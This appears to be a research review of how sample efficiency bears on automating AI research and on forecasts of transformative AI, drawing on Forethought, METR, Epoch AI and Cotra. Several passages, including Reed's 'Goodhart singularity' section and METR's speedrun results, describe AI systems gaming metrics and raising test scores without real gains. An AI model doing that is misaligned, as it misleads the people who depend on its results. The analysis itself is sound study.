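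A trained model can also use its working memory to learn what is new about a project from few samples, but this takes a lot of memory. Dwarkesh Podcast's *What I've been thinking about this weekend* (2026) calculates that Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, uses 320 kilobytes of working memory for each token in its prompt. Its weights have room for only 0.075 bits per token of pretraining text, about 35 million times less. The model can therefore keep far more detail about a project's notes than about its pretraining text, but the memory required limits how much of a long project it can hold at once.

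### Patel's change of mind

In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, published on 13 November, Patel (2026) now expects AI systems to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years at most. His forecast changed because he revised his view of the work of AI research, not because he decided that models learn efficiently. In a discussion eleven days later, he still described them as lacking basic learning abilities.

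Patel's main evidence comes from mathematics. In 2023, models could not reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous open questions. Patel attributes such results to the models' persistence and their ability to connect ideas from neighbouring fields. The philosopher Toby Ord objects that there is very little evidence that AI systems can ask powerful questions or discover new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that this matters less in AI research, because mathematicians mainly want understanding, while an AI company wants a training recipe that works, even if nobody knows why. He thinks the transformer supports this view, because researchers had already identified its central idea, attention, before the 2017 paper. A friend of his at an AI company believes someone could have invented the transformer two years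 earlier.

The analogy is weakest when it comes to checking results. A computer can check a formal proof exactly and with little computation, whereas a promising result in a small training run may disappear in a large one. Cindy Wu objects that choosing a measure that models can't game is most of the work. Patel (2026) tries to answer this objection in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* and suggests several measures, including a model's loss on text it has not seen, how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game, and whether a model trained only on texts from before 1700 could work out general relativity.

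The video game test measures sample efficiency, so automated researchers could try to improve sample efficiency directly. Qiushi Engine appears to have done this on a tiny scale in the BabyLM challenge. But developers can also raise scores on unfamiliar games by having a model practise on similar ones, so Wu's objection applies to this measure too.

Patel also reports a study with Jerry Han, a Princeton student. They compared public training corpora and model architectures from 2019 to 2026 and found that better data explained more of the progress in pretraining than better architectures did. The data improved mainly through better filtering and synthetic text, which machine learning researchers can produce without expertise in other fields. In June, Patel treated the importance of data as a sign of how poorly models learn. He now argues that automated researchers could do the data work themselves.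 However, the study covers only pretraining, and filtering web text doesn't replace the hundreds of experts who, according to his June essay, teach a model each new skill in post-training.

### Shortages of quantity, quality and coverage

Tom Davidson's Forethought essay makes the most detailed case that slow learning will delay AI progress without stopping it. Davidson distinguishes three ways of running short of data and considers their effects before and after AI systems match human researchers. The second period is a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI software faster and faster without any growth in hardware.

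| What is in short supply | Before AI matches human researchers | During a software intelligence explosion |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity: more data of a kind the company already has | Already reduces the gains from larger pretraining runs | Little effect |
| Quality: better demonstrations of the same skills | Already reduces the gains from larger pretraining runs | A slowdown once data must be better than top experts can produce |
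| Coverage: data on skills missing from the corpus | Possibly a long delay, if reinforcement learning transfers poorly | A slowdown as new methods replace those that people have written about |

Forethought accepts that a lack of data could significantly delay the automation of AI research (middle column), and says it has not focused on the period before automation. The title of its essay, *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion*, refers to what happens afterwards. The essay therefore leaves open when AI will match human researchers.

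Forethought isn't worried about the quantity of data in the later period, because software progress means getting the same results from less computation and data. Researchers also don't need a new corpus for every experiment.

Data quality is a bigger problem. So far, developers have improved their data by removing bad text and paying better experts, which can only raise its quality to the level of those experts. To go further, AI systems have to use more computation on each demonstration to make it better than any that exist, or set problems that are hard to solve but easy to check. Forethought expects this to slow progress when data reaches the human level, but adds that data is already near that level in many areas, and that if progress there hasn't slowed, the effect is probably small.

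### The paradigm tax

Forethought's most original argument is that AI systems could match human researchers, make an important discovery, and then fall behind people again when they try to build on it. Today's models understand the transformer because people have written millions of posts, tutorials and programs about it. If automated researchers invented something better, only a few papers would describe it at first. A person could read those papers and begin experimenting, but a model that learns slowly would understand the new design much less well than the old one. Forethought calls this disadvantage the paradigm tax.

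Adding the new papers to the next model's training data wouldn't solve the problem, because models learned about the transformer from many varied explanations and working examples, not just the original paper. AI systems would have to write a similar range of material about the new ideas, and models often learn less from such synthetic text than from human writing. A company could also improve training methods or in-context learning, but that would take effort too. If it avoided unfamiliar designs instead, it would miss some of the best ideas, and progress would still slow.

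The size of the tax depends partly on how much a model can learn from its prompt. The Kalamang experiments suggest that a model could work with a new design if it had the paper and code in its prompt, but that it would rely mostly on worked examples, and a new invention has few. The tax should be lower for a small change to the transformer than for a replacement, since most of what the model knows would still apply.

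### Why Forethought expects less than a twofold delay

Forethought would be surprised if data shortages made a software intelligence explosion take more than twice as long. This is a judgement, not a calculation, and it assumes that the handicap from data shortages stays about the same from one generation of AI to the next. To see why that assumption matters, suppose that four successive generations would take 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months to develop without shortages.

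| Generation | No shortage (months) | Each generation takes 50% longer | Handicap starts at 50% longer, and the multiplier then doubles each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 18 | 18 |
| 2 | 6 | 9 | 18 |
| 3 | 3 | 4.5 | 18 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 2.25 | 18 |
| Total | 22.5 | 33.75 | 72 |

A constant handicap makes the whole process take 50% longer, but the process still accelerates because each generation takes half as long as the one before. If the handicap grows, the acceleration disappears.

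Forethought argues that the handicap would stay constant because every new paradigm starts without a corpus, so the second should be no harder to master than the first. It also expects the paradigm tax to end once AI systems develop good enough ways of learning. However, each new paradigm could make more of the human-written corpus irrelevant. The handicap would then grow until the learning methods caught up, and nobody knows whether the corpus would lose relevance faster than those methods improved.

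Even a slowly growing handicap could matter if an intelligence explosion is only just possible without it. Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models a world with fixed computing power and human labour, and finds a self-sustaining acceleration in 49% of simulations. The biggest source of uncertainty is how fast AI systems improve at producing research from a given amount of computation. This differs from sample efficiency, but the paradigm tax would reduce that rate of improvement. Naam's *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026) estimates that the feedback from AI to AI research would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself.

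Forethought describes another problem that could stop the acceleration. Some advances work better in larger training runs, which need more computation and data. Without growth in computation, software progress might be only half as fast. Forethought classifies this problem as a shortage of computation, so its estimate of a less than twofold delay doesn't include the problem.

### The Goodhart singularity

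Reed accepts that AI may automate AI research but doubts that superintelligence in other fields would quickly follow. His title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. He argues that automated researchers working in isolation would improve their test scores without becoming much better at the activities the tests represent.

Reed first argues that models are good at programming partly because public code is a record of the work itself. For most other jobs, the training data contain only descriptions and advice, which he compares to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games. Greater sample efficiency doesn't solve this problem, because a model that needs a thousandth as many records of diplomatic negotiations still needs some.

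Reed also doubts that simulations can fill the gap, because AI systems would have no way to check them against reality. Even in programming, he notes, software maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that pass automatic grading on a popular benchmark. Other data don't exist until an AI system enters a market and people respond to it.

Forethought agrees that AI will need real-world data but thinks it can collect that data later. AlphaZero's learning algorithm can master both chess and Go, even though a network trained on chess can't play Go. Automated researchers would therefore only have to discover an efficient learning algorithm, which they could test on digital tasks very different from the ones they used to develop it. Once they had the algorithm, 1,000 people recording a job for four months would supply about 300 years of experience.

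Reed asks how the researchers could recognise a good learning algorithm without a realistic range of problems. The history of the transformer gives some support to both sides. The transformer was designed to translate text and turned out to work for images and sound, but people confirmed this by training it on images and sound. Checking whether an algorithm transfers does take data, though probably much less than teaching a model every job.

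Reed's objection is weaker for AI research itself, because the company can observe the real activity and measure the results. His argument therefore doesn't show that automating AI research requires human-level sample efficiency. It suggests that the consequences of automation might stay confined to AI research and similar fields for longer than Forethought expects.

### Lambert's objection to human-like learning as a goal

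In a comment on Patel's June essay on the Dwarkesh Podcast website, Nathan Lambert compares the focus on sample efficiency to the bad career strategy of working on weaknesses instead of using strengths. He says the brain proves that efficient learning is possible, but reproducing it might take $100 trillion of research. In Interconnects' *Contra Dwarkesh on Continual Learning* (2025), he wrote that the industry was trying to get from the Wright brothers' aeroplane to the Boeing 737 as quickly as possible, and was no longer trying to build a bird.

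Patel agrees that companies should keep improving what works, but replies that comparing models with people shows what remains to be solved before AGI. He adds that if models are already this useful without learning efficiently, models that learned efficiently would be far more powerful.

Lambert is mainly advising developers, while Patel is trying to predict what AI will be able to do. Lambert's objection implies that AI could transform the economy without learning as people do, but he doesn't conclude that AI will soon run its own research. In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, he says that a runaway process would require models to keep improving themselves, each model to bring larger gains than the last, and no new friction to slow the process.

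A reply under *State of play of AI progress* defends *AI 2027*, the scenario Lambert was criticising. According to the reply, the scenario assumes that automating programming alone would make research about five times as fast. Making it 25 times as fast would require systems that beat people at all of AI research, including the messy parts. The scenario allows about five years of progress at the human pace between these two stages. Both sides therefore agree that research is harder to automate than programming, but they disagree about how much harder it is.

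### Agents at small budgets and people at large ones

METR has proposed measuring an agent's expenditure horizon, which is the budget at which the agent and a person, working separately on a research problem, would achieve the same improvement. The agent achieves more than the person on smaller budgets and less on larger ones.

METR tried this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. It asked two prolific contributors how long their improvements had taken, and estimated from their answers that cutting the training time by 1% takes about 16 hours of human work, or about $2,500 at $150 an hour. It then gave AI agents the record-setting program from March 2026, which trained the model in 85.56 seconds, and spent more than $10,000 on their attempts to improve it.

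The horizons ranged from zero to about $3,000. With $3,000, people would achieve a speed-up of about 1.2%, so even the best agents had gained only about one second when people caught up. The apparent improvements from GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 disappeared when METR retested them. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 found real improvements, though METR thinks the contest's maintainer would accept only about 70% of their contributions.

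Even if an agent beats a person on a $1,000 budget, a company can't get ten times the gain by running it ten times. METR explains this by comparing research to picking apples. An agent picks the low apples quickly and cheaply but can't reach the high ones, so sending it back to the same tree achieves little. On two earlier benchmarks, RE-Bench and PaperBench, agents also did better than people at small budgets and worse at large ones.

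We would expect this from a learner that knows a great deal but learns slowly. It would apply the tricks it already knew and then gain little from its own experiments, while a person would keep learning about the program. But the experiment doesn't isolate learning, so poor planning or a lack of original ideas could produce the same curve. A direct test would be to erase an agent's notes halfway through and see whether its progress slowed. If it didn't, the agent had probably learned little from its experiments.

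The estimate also has practical limits. Experiments accounted for 70 to 90% of the cost of most runs, and METR thinks a better setup would be much cheaper, though it doubts that the agents would get much further. The developers may have trained their models on this contest, which would make the agents look better than they are on new problems. The test excludes people working with agents, which is how companies now use them. Newer models such as GPT-6 Astra might also do better. If agents stayed ahead at every budget, the horizon would no longer exist. METR says that if this happened across all of frontier AI research, the research would count as automated under many definitions.

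### How much research AI already does

Patel cites Anthropic's index of how much of its own AI research Claude "leads". The estimated share rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to rate this, and people still supervised the work. Even if Claude did that 26% instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go only 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. Any larger speed-up would have to come from help with the other 74%.

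OpenAI said in September that it had reached its goal of an automated research intern, which it defines as a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. People still set the priorities. Patel adds that the top 10% of OpenAI's researchers by usage increased their use of internal coding agents from about $1,000 a day at the start of the summer to over $7,000 by the end of August. These figures don't measure how much the researchers discover with the agents.

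Kirgis and colleagues tested research judgement more directly in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026). They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. This fits the view that models are better at carrying out research than at judging it, though two cases can't establish a general limit.

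The best outside evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which followed an 11-week investigation. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR is confident that faster growth in training computation doesn't explain this.

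Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate of how fast progress is relative to before ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if one includes other companies' models. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. Taken literally, this means that AI contributed 0.72 of the 0.9 increase from 1 to 1.9. Without AI, progress would have been 1.18 times as fast as before, so AI sped it up by a factor of about 1.6 (1.9 / 1.18).

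Much of this evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, where one would expect slow learners to do best. It also depends on models that the public can't use. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that results from the public models alone could reflect a single jump, with no lasting change in the rate of progress. He thinks including the unreleased models rules this out.

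Staff who use Anthropic's best internal model say they are about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. If they are right, something other than their own work must limit progress, such as the time experiments take. But they may be wrong. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic survey and judged it to be weak evidence, partly because it had few respondents and people rarely answer such questions accurately.

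Outsiders can't check METR's conclusions properly, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defends this in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying the details are commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. He also says METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. Still, METR considers it plausible in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the company's models had already crossed its early warning threshold for automated research by July.

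### Automation without a measured rise in data efficiency

AI systems took on much more research work during 2026, and no public measurement shows a matching rise in the data efficiency of training. Anthropic may have made an undisclosed improvement, but unless it was vast, models that still need far more data than people are already speeding up AI research. Human-level sample efficiency is therefore not necessary for substantial automation.

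Learning efficiency may still have mattered. Over the same year, models improved greatly on ARC-AGI-3. If they became more useful in research because they got better at working out unfamiliar problems from a few observations, sample efficiency did matter, and counting pretraining tokens doesn't measure that improvement. Better programming skills, longer working memory and more agents could also explain why models became more useful, and there isn't enough public evidence to tell these explanations apart.

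Companies automate the easiest tasks first, so Anthropic's index could rise steeply and then level off if the remaining tasks require learning from very few examples. But even then, if AI did 90% of the work instantly and people did the remaining 10% at their current pace, research would go ten times as fast. AI might therefore need human-level sample efficiency to replace people in research entirely, but not to reach AI–human parity, which Forethought defines by total output.

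The paradigm tax offers a way to test this. If a company replaced the transformer with a very different design and its AI systems then led a smaller share of the research until they had trained on a large new corpus, slow learning would clearly be limiting them. If their share held steady, in-context learning would probably be good enough.

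## Turning a sample-efficiency trend into a date

Forecasters could calculate when models would match people in sample efficiency if they knew the size of the gap and how fast it was closing. Depending on the comparison, the answer ranges from "already" to decades from now. Two well-known forecasts, Ajeya Cotra's biological anchors and Epoch AI's Direct Approach, build assumptions about samples into an estimate of how much computation training would take, rather than measuring the gap. Many forecasters now instead extrapolate the length of the tasks that models can complete.

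### The gap and the rate

Suppose models need g times as much data as people, and this ratio shrinks by a factor of r every year. It reaches 1 after

t = ln(g)/ln(r) years

The table shows the results for some invented gaps and rates. These results are illustrations, not forecasts, because nobody has measured the rate for language models.

| Gap | Closing 1.5-fold a year | Closing 3-fold a year |
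|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.7 years | 2.1 years |
| 1,000 | 17 years | 6.3 years |
| 1,000,000 | 34 years | 12.6 years |

Errors in counting make little difference to the date because the formula uses the logarithm of the gap. If the true gap is twice the estimate, the date is 0.6 years later at the faster rate and 1.7 years later at the slower one.

The choice of comparison matters much more. DeepSeek-V4 trained on 165,000 tokens for every word Patel's adult has heard or read, and closing that gap at the slower rate would take 30 years. The rough estimate for in-context learning started at a factor of 30, which would take eight years. On ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra already needs about half as many actions as the human baseline, so the formula gives a negative number of years. Better data can't settle which comparison to use, because that depends on which kind of learning AI research requires.

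The rate also has to measure the same kind of learning as the gap. For example, a yearly reduction in the pretraining text models need wouldn't show how quickly they are getting better at learning from a prompt. The rate may not stay constant either, because automated researchers could increase it, while gains from methods such as ensembles might be available only once.

To get from a reliable date for closing the gap to a date for automated research, a forecaster also needs the probability that human-level efficiency is necessary and the probability that it is sufficient. Evidence from 2026 makes it doubtful that human-level efficiency is necessary for substantial automation. Suppose a forecaster wants the chance of AI–human parity within ten years, and the gap is a factor of 1,000. They think there is a 30% chance that parity requires closing the gap. They give parity a 50% chance if it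 doesn't, and a 60% chance if it does and the gap closes within the ten years.

At the slower rate the gap takes 17 years to close, so the total probability is 0.7 × 0.5, or 35%. At the faster rate it closes in about six years, which adds 0.3 × 0.6 and brings the total to 53%. But if the forecaster were 90% sure that closing the gap was necessary, the total at the slower rate would be 0.1 × 0.5, or 5%. In this example, changing the judgement about necessity affects the total more than doubling or tripling the rate does.

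### Biological anchors

*Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), by Cotra, then a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, estimated when a developer could afford to train a "transformative" model, meaning one that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra estimated how much computation the training would take with 2020 methods, then projected how quickly computation would get cheaper, budgets would grow and algorithms would improve.

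Most of the weight in her estimate rests on a product of three factors:

training computation = model size × number of samples × effective horizon length

Model size here means the computation a model uses per "subjective second", the time it takes to process as much data as a person does in one second. Cotra based this on estimates of the brain's computing power. The number of samples came from scaling laws, so it grew with the model's size. In its summary of the report, Epoch AI describes the effective horizon length as roughly how much data it takes to tell whether a change to the model has made it better or worse. This is clear almost immediately when a model predicts the next word, but it may take weeks to find out when the model plans an experiment, and each sample then requires weeks of experience.

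Nobody knew which horizon was right, so Cotra divided her probability among three ranges. Epoch AI's summary doesn't give a separate date for each range, but we can use the gap formula to estimate how far apart the dates are. The last two columns use two growth rates for effective computation, which is computation adjusted for better algorithms. Cotra expected about 3.6-fold growth a year, and the actual rate has been closer to 10.7-fold.

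| Horizon | Length of one sample | Computation (operations) | Weight | Delay relative to short horizon, 3.6-fold growth | Delay, 10.7-fold growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 1 second to 17 minutes | 10³² | 15% | none | none |
| Medium | 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% | 4.5 years | 2.4 years |
| Long | 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁷ | 20% | 9 years | 4.9 years |

The real differences in Cotra's model would be larger, because she expected spending to grow more slowly after 2025.

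She gave three other anchors a combined 25%. One was the computation of all nervous systems during evolution (about 10⁴¹ operations). For another, she assumed that a model would have about as many parameters as the human genome has bytes. For the "lifetime anchor", she assumed that a machine could learn about as efficiently as a person growing up, which would take about 10²⁸ operations. The medium-horizon estimate is three million times higher, so one could treat that factor as the extra computation needed because of inefficient learning in Cotra's model. She gave the lifetime anchor only 5%, partly because engineers rarely match nature's efficiency, and partly because it implied that existing systems might already have been transformative. The last 10% covered the possibility that every anchor was too low.

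The combined distribution gave an 8% chance of transformative AI before 2030 and 47% before 2050, with a median of 2052.

### Why Cotra changed her forecast

In 2020 Cotra thought a transformative model would probably have to learn new skills efficiently. She expected developers to achieve this through meta-learning, which trains a model to get better at learning. Each training sample would be one complete attempt to master something difficult, such as a new branch of mathematics, and would take hours or longer. This was a major reason for the long horizons in her estimate.

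Two years later, Cotra (2022), in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, put the chance of transformative AI at 15% by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. Her median moved from about 2050 to 2040 without any measured change in sample efficiency, and she had seen little evidence that models were learning more like people. She moved it because she now thought that automating most of the work of machine learning research would be enough to lead to transformative AI, and that models could do this after training on short tasks and large amounts of code. Those models could then help develop more efficient learning.

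She also said that a model would show evidence of human-like efficiency if it performed well on language tasks after training on only as many words as a person encounters in a lifetime. The BabyLM challenge now tests roughly this, and its models still fall well short of people on most abilities.

Cotra's report assumed that the number of samples should grow as N^0.8, where N is the number of parameters, but the Chinchilla results implied that it should grow in proportion to N. If a transformative model has to be as large as a brain, it needs more data than she had assumed, which moves the forecast date later. Commenters on the *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* found this strange, because Chinchilla's approach reached any given loss with less compute and so should have moved the date earlier. Both conclusions are valid, because the first holds the model's size fixed and the second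 holds its performance fixed.

One commenter gave a reason to hold performance constant instead of size. An animal would need a longer life or faster senses to get much more data, so animals may have evolved larger brains than they would have if data were easier to get. If so, a developer with plenty of text could match human performance with a network smaller than the brain.

Another commenter worried that the report's median of 22 trillion samples far exceeded the available public text, which one estimate put at 3.2 trillion tokens. Developers did find that much data, since DeepSeek-V4 was trained on 33 trillion tokens. But a token of text is a sample with a very short horizon, and there are far fewer month-long research projects to train on.

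### What went wrong with the forecast

Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective, concludes that Cotra was right about the importance of computation and roughly right about the growth of spending and the falling price of chips. Her largest error was underestimating algorithmic progress. She expected algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year, while Epoch AI later estimated 200%. She had relied mainly on one study of image classifiers, and warned that she had spent the least time on this part.

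Training GPT-3 in 2020 took about 10²³ operations, and the medium-horizon estimate was 3 × 10¹¹ times higher. By the gap formula, closing that gap takes 21 years at 3.6-fold growth a year. Raising only the algorithmic part of the rate, from 30% to 200%, shortens this to 12 or 13 years. The full 10.7-fold rate shortens it to 11, which would bring the date to about 2031. Correcting the growth rate moved the date by more than switching from a medium to a long horizon would have, although Cotra had considered the horizon length her largest uncertainty.

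The correction is open to dispute. Byrnes's estimate for the learning algorithm alone is about 30% a year, the same as Cotra's. If he is right, Cotra's number was accurate for the learning algorithm but left out other things that made models better.

Critics in the early 2020s raised other objections. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, argued that the computing power of brains reveals little about what a machine needs, and that a new method could make the calculation irrelevant. Astral Codex Ten replies that no new method has done so yet. The blogger Nostalgebraist complained that a complicated model depended on one or two crude guesses. He mainly meant the guess about Moore's law, the steady improvement of computer chips, but he also mentioned the one about algorithmic progress, which turned out to be wrong.

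Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, objected that Cotra used single values for quantities that should have been distributions. Single values can distort the forecast date as well as its apparent confidence. If a 1,000-fold gap is equally likely to shrink by a factor of 1.5 or 3 each year, the expected time to close it is 11.7 years. Using the average factor of 2.25 gives only 8.5 years.

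The framework can in principle accommodate the claim that data matters more than computation, and this is a common reply to the claim. In a review of the draft report, one reader suggests raising the estimated requirement and replacing the trend in algorithms with a trend in data gathering. To do this, the forecaster would need a series of data-efficiency measurements, which nobody has published.

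### The Direct Approach

In 2023, Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI proposed a way to avoid comparisons with the brain. They reasoned that if a model could write scientific papers that experts couldn't distinguish from those of human scientists, it could probably do much of the scientists' work. Scaling laws might then predict how much training such a model would need.

The link between the two comes from information theory. A model's excess loss over a perfect predictor, L − E in the Chinchilla formula, is the average evidence that each token of human text gives an ideal judge that a person wrote it and not the model. To reach odds of 10 to 1, the judge needs a total of ln(10), or 2.3 units of evidence, so the number of tokens required is

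k = 2.3/(L − E)

With the corrected constants, Chinchilla's excess loss is about 0.156, so an ideal judge would need 15 tokens. Epoch AI polled its staff on how many times more tokens a person would need, which it calls the "slowdown factor", and the median answer was 53. By that estimate, a person would need about 800 tokens of Chinchilla's text.

The target is much harder to reach. Epoch AI's range for how much text a judge should need before spotting the model is 2,000 to 222,000 tokens, with a midpoint of about 21,000. Dividing the midpoint by 53 gives about 400 tokens for an ideal judge, so the excess loss has to fall to 2.3/400, or about 0.0058. The Chinchilla formula then gives the network size and amount of training text that reach this excess loss with the least compute, but the result depends heavily on the formula's constants.

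| | Constants Epoch AI used | Corrected constants |
|---|---|---|
| Training text (tokens) | 1.8 × 10¹⁸ | 1.1 × 10¹⁶ |
| Computation (operations) | 9 × 10³³ | 6 × 10³¹ |

The correction reduces the text needed by a factor of about 160 and the computation by a factor of about 140. At 10.7-fold growth a year, that would bring the date forward by two years. Most of the difference comes from the exponent for data, so this forecast, like Cotra's, depends on an assumption about sample efficiency. Even the reduced amount of text is over 300 times the size of DeepSeek-V4's corpus.

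Epoch AI calls its result a soft upper bound, because someone may find a way to automate reasoning that takes less compute than imitating human text. It therefore moved the whole distribution towards 10²⁵ operations, about the size of the largest training run in 2023, by reducing each estimate's distance from that figure to five sevenths on a logarithmic scale. An estimate of 10³⁴ becomes roughly 10³¹. After projecting trends in investment, chips and algorithms, Epoch AI reached a median date of 2029 for transformative AI, with a 10% chance that it arrives by 2025 and a 10% chance that it arrives after 2084.

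The median date hasn't arrived, so the forecast may still prove right, but the bound could be too high or too low. The formula comes from web text, and Epoch AI had no reliable data on how quickly trained judges can spot a model. Developers have also improved models through reinforcement learning, which aims at correct answers rather than imitation of human text. A model could do useful research even if its style made it easy to recognise.

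The bound could also be too low, because a model can have a low average loss and still make rare but serious mistakes. A typical paper has about 5,600 tokens, so an excess loss of 0.0058 per token adds up to about 32 over the whole paper. That would allow six places where the model gives the correct step less than a hundredth of the probability it should. If those were the places where the author had an original idea, the model could fool a hurried judge without being able to do the research.

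### Extrapolating time horizons

METR's time horizon measures what a trained model can do, regardless of how much data it needed. METR gives software tasks to people and models, and fits a curve that relates a model's success to how long each task takes a person. The horizon is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists horizons of 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

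The calculation resembles the one for the efficiency gap:

t = doubling time × log₂(required horizon/current horizon)

Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) suggested that AI research might speed up substantially once models could complete month-long tasks 80% of the time. With task length doubling every 170 days, that was four years away, or between eight and nine doublings. If task length doubles every four months instead, the same progress takes less than three years.

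The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, uses this method to forecast the "Automated Coder", the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both had shortened their estimates of the doubling time from 5.5 months, to 4 months (Kokotajlo) and 4.5 months (Lifland). Kokotajlo had also reduced the horizon he thought necessary, at 80% reliability, from three years to one.

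At a doubling time of four months, that reduction brings the date forward by only about six months. Even requiring a horizon of three years instead of one month delays the date by less than two years. The horizon method is therefore much less sensitive to its target than the efficiency method is to its choice of comparison, provided that growth continues and some finite horizon is enough. The AI Futures Project doubts that any finite horizon is enough.

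### The ceiling on measurement

METR's original tasks have become too easy to measure the best models precisely. Opus 4.6 succeeded at least once on 14 of the 19 tasks that would take a person more than eight hours. The 95% confidence interval for its time horizon runs from about 5 to 66 hours. Measured from o1, the time horizon has doubled every 4.7 months if the lower end is right and every 2.1 months if the upper end is. Lee concludes that the apparent acceleration could be a statistical artefact.

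The scale also has a problem with shorter tasks. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. It found that difficulty for models hardly changes between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30, and rises fairly steadily elsewhere. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Models crossed most of the easy range in the period from GPT-4 to o1, so it can't explain why the horizon has grown even faster since then.

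METR responded to the ceiling in November with *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which adds much longer tasks and some that require judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still improving exponentially, but the models did worse on the new judgement tasks. METR asked the models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Both tasks are closer to choosing a research direction than ordinary programming is.

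### From benchmark tasks to research

Skill at METR's tasks may not carry over to real work. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace knowledge workers, because the tasks are unrealistic and the human times come from a small, biased sample. METR acknowledges some of the ways its original tasks are unrealistic: a computer can score all of them, none involves working with other people or agents, and few penalize mistakes severely.

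A constant bias would shift the date without changing the trend's growth rate. If real tasks were always ten times as hard as test tasks of the same length, the date would be 3.3 doublings later, or just over a year. A growing bias would be more serious, and Naam believes, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, that the bias is growing. He finds that AI inside OpenAI and Google completes much shorter tasks than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. At 80% success, OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than the *AI 2027* scenario or the METR trend implied. Five months is a short period, and staff may give models harder work as the models improve, which would hide some of the progress. Still, the evidence is relevant because it comes from the tasks that a forecast of automated research is about.

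Cotra, who now works at METR, gives a reason the benchmark might understate future progress. In January 2026 she predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year. By March, in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), she expected more than 100 hours. She argues that a one-hour task is hard to divide, while a year-long project is mostly a collection of shorter tasks. If so, a model that could reliably do 80-hour tasks might be able to keep a project of any length going, with some copies managing the work of others. She doubts this would work completely, because dividing a six-month project well enough could itself take two months.

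If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the horizon becomes infinite after 4/(1 − 0.9), or 40 months, whereas with a constant doubling time it always stays finite. The AI Futures Project considers the disagreement over whether doubling times shrink one of the method's main weaknesses, because the existing data can't settle it and it can change the date enormously.

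### Coding speed-up and revenue

Later in 2026, the AI Futures Project added two other ways to forecast when the Automated Coder will arrive. One extrapolates coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. The other extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company. In the simple version of the uplift model, uplift minus 1 grows exponentially, so an AI that gives no help counts as zero.

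Kokotajlo's median estimates are a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months for the uplift minus 1, and an uplift of 20 for the Automated Coder. Growing from 2 to 20 would therefore take 5 × log₂(19/1), or 21 months. If the current uplift is 1.04, which he treats as roughly a lower bound, reaching 20 would take 44 months. If the current uplift is 4, as Anthropic's staff reported in April, it would take 13 months.

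Uplift measures something closer to research than a benchmark score does, but most of the evidence comes from employees' guesses. A commenter objects that even an enormous uplift doesn't show that AI could work without human programmers. By Amdahl's law, a 20-fold uplift means people still do up to 5% of the original work, and the project might fail without it. A better sign would be AI systems completing projects with no programmers.

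All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo slightly more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because all three methods depend on the same underlying trend in AI capabilities, and the forecasters chose the parameters themselves. They say they tried not to look at the results first, but can't rule out unconscious bias.

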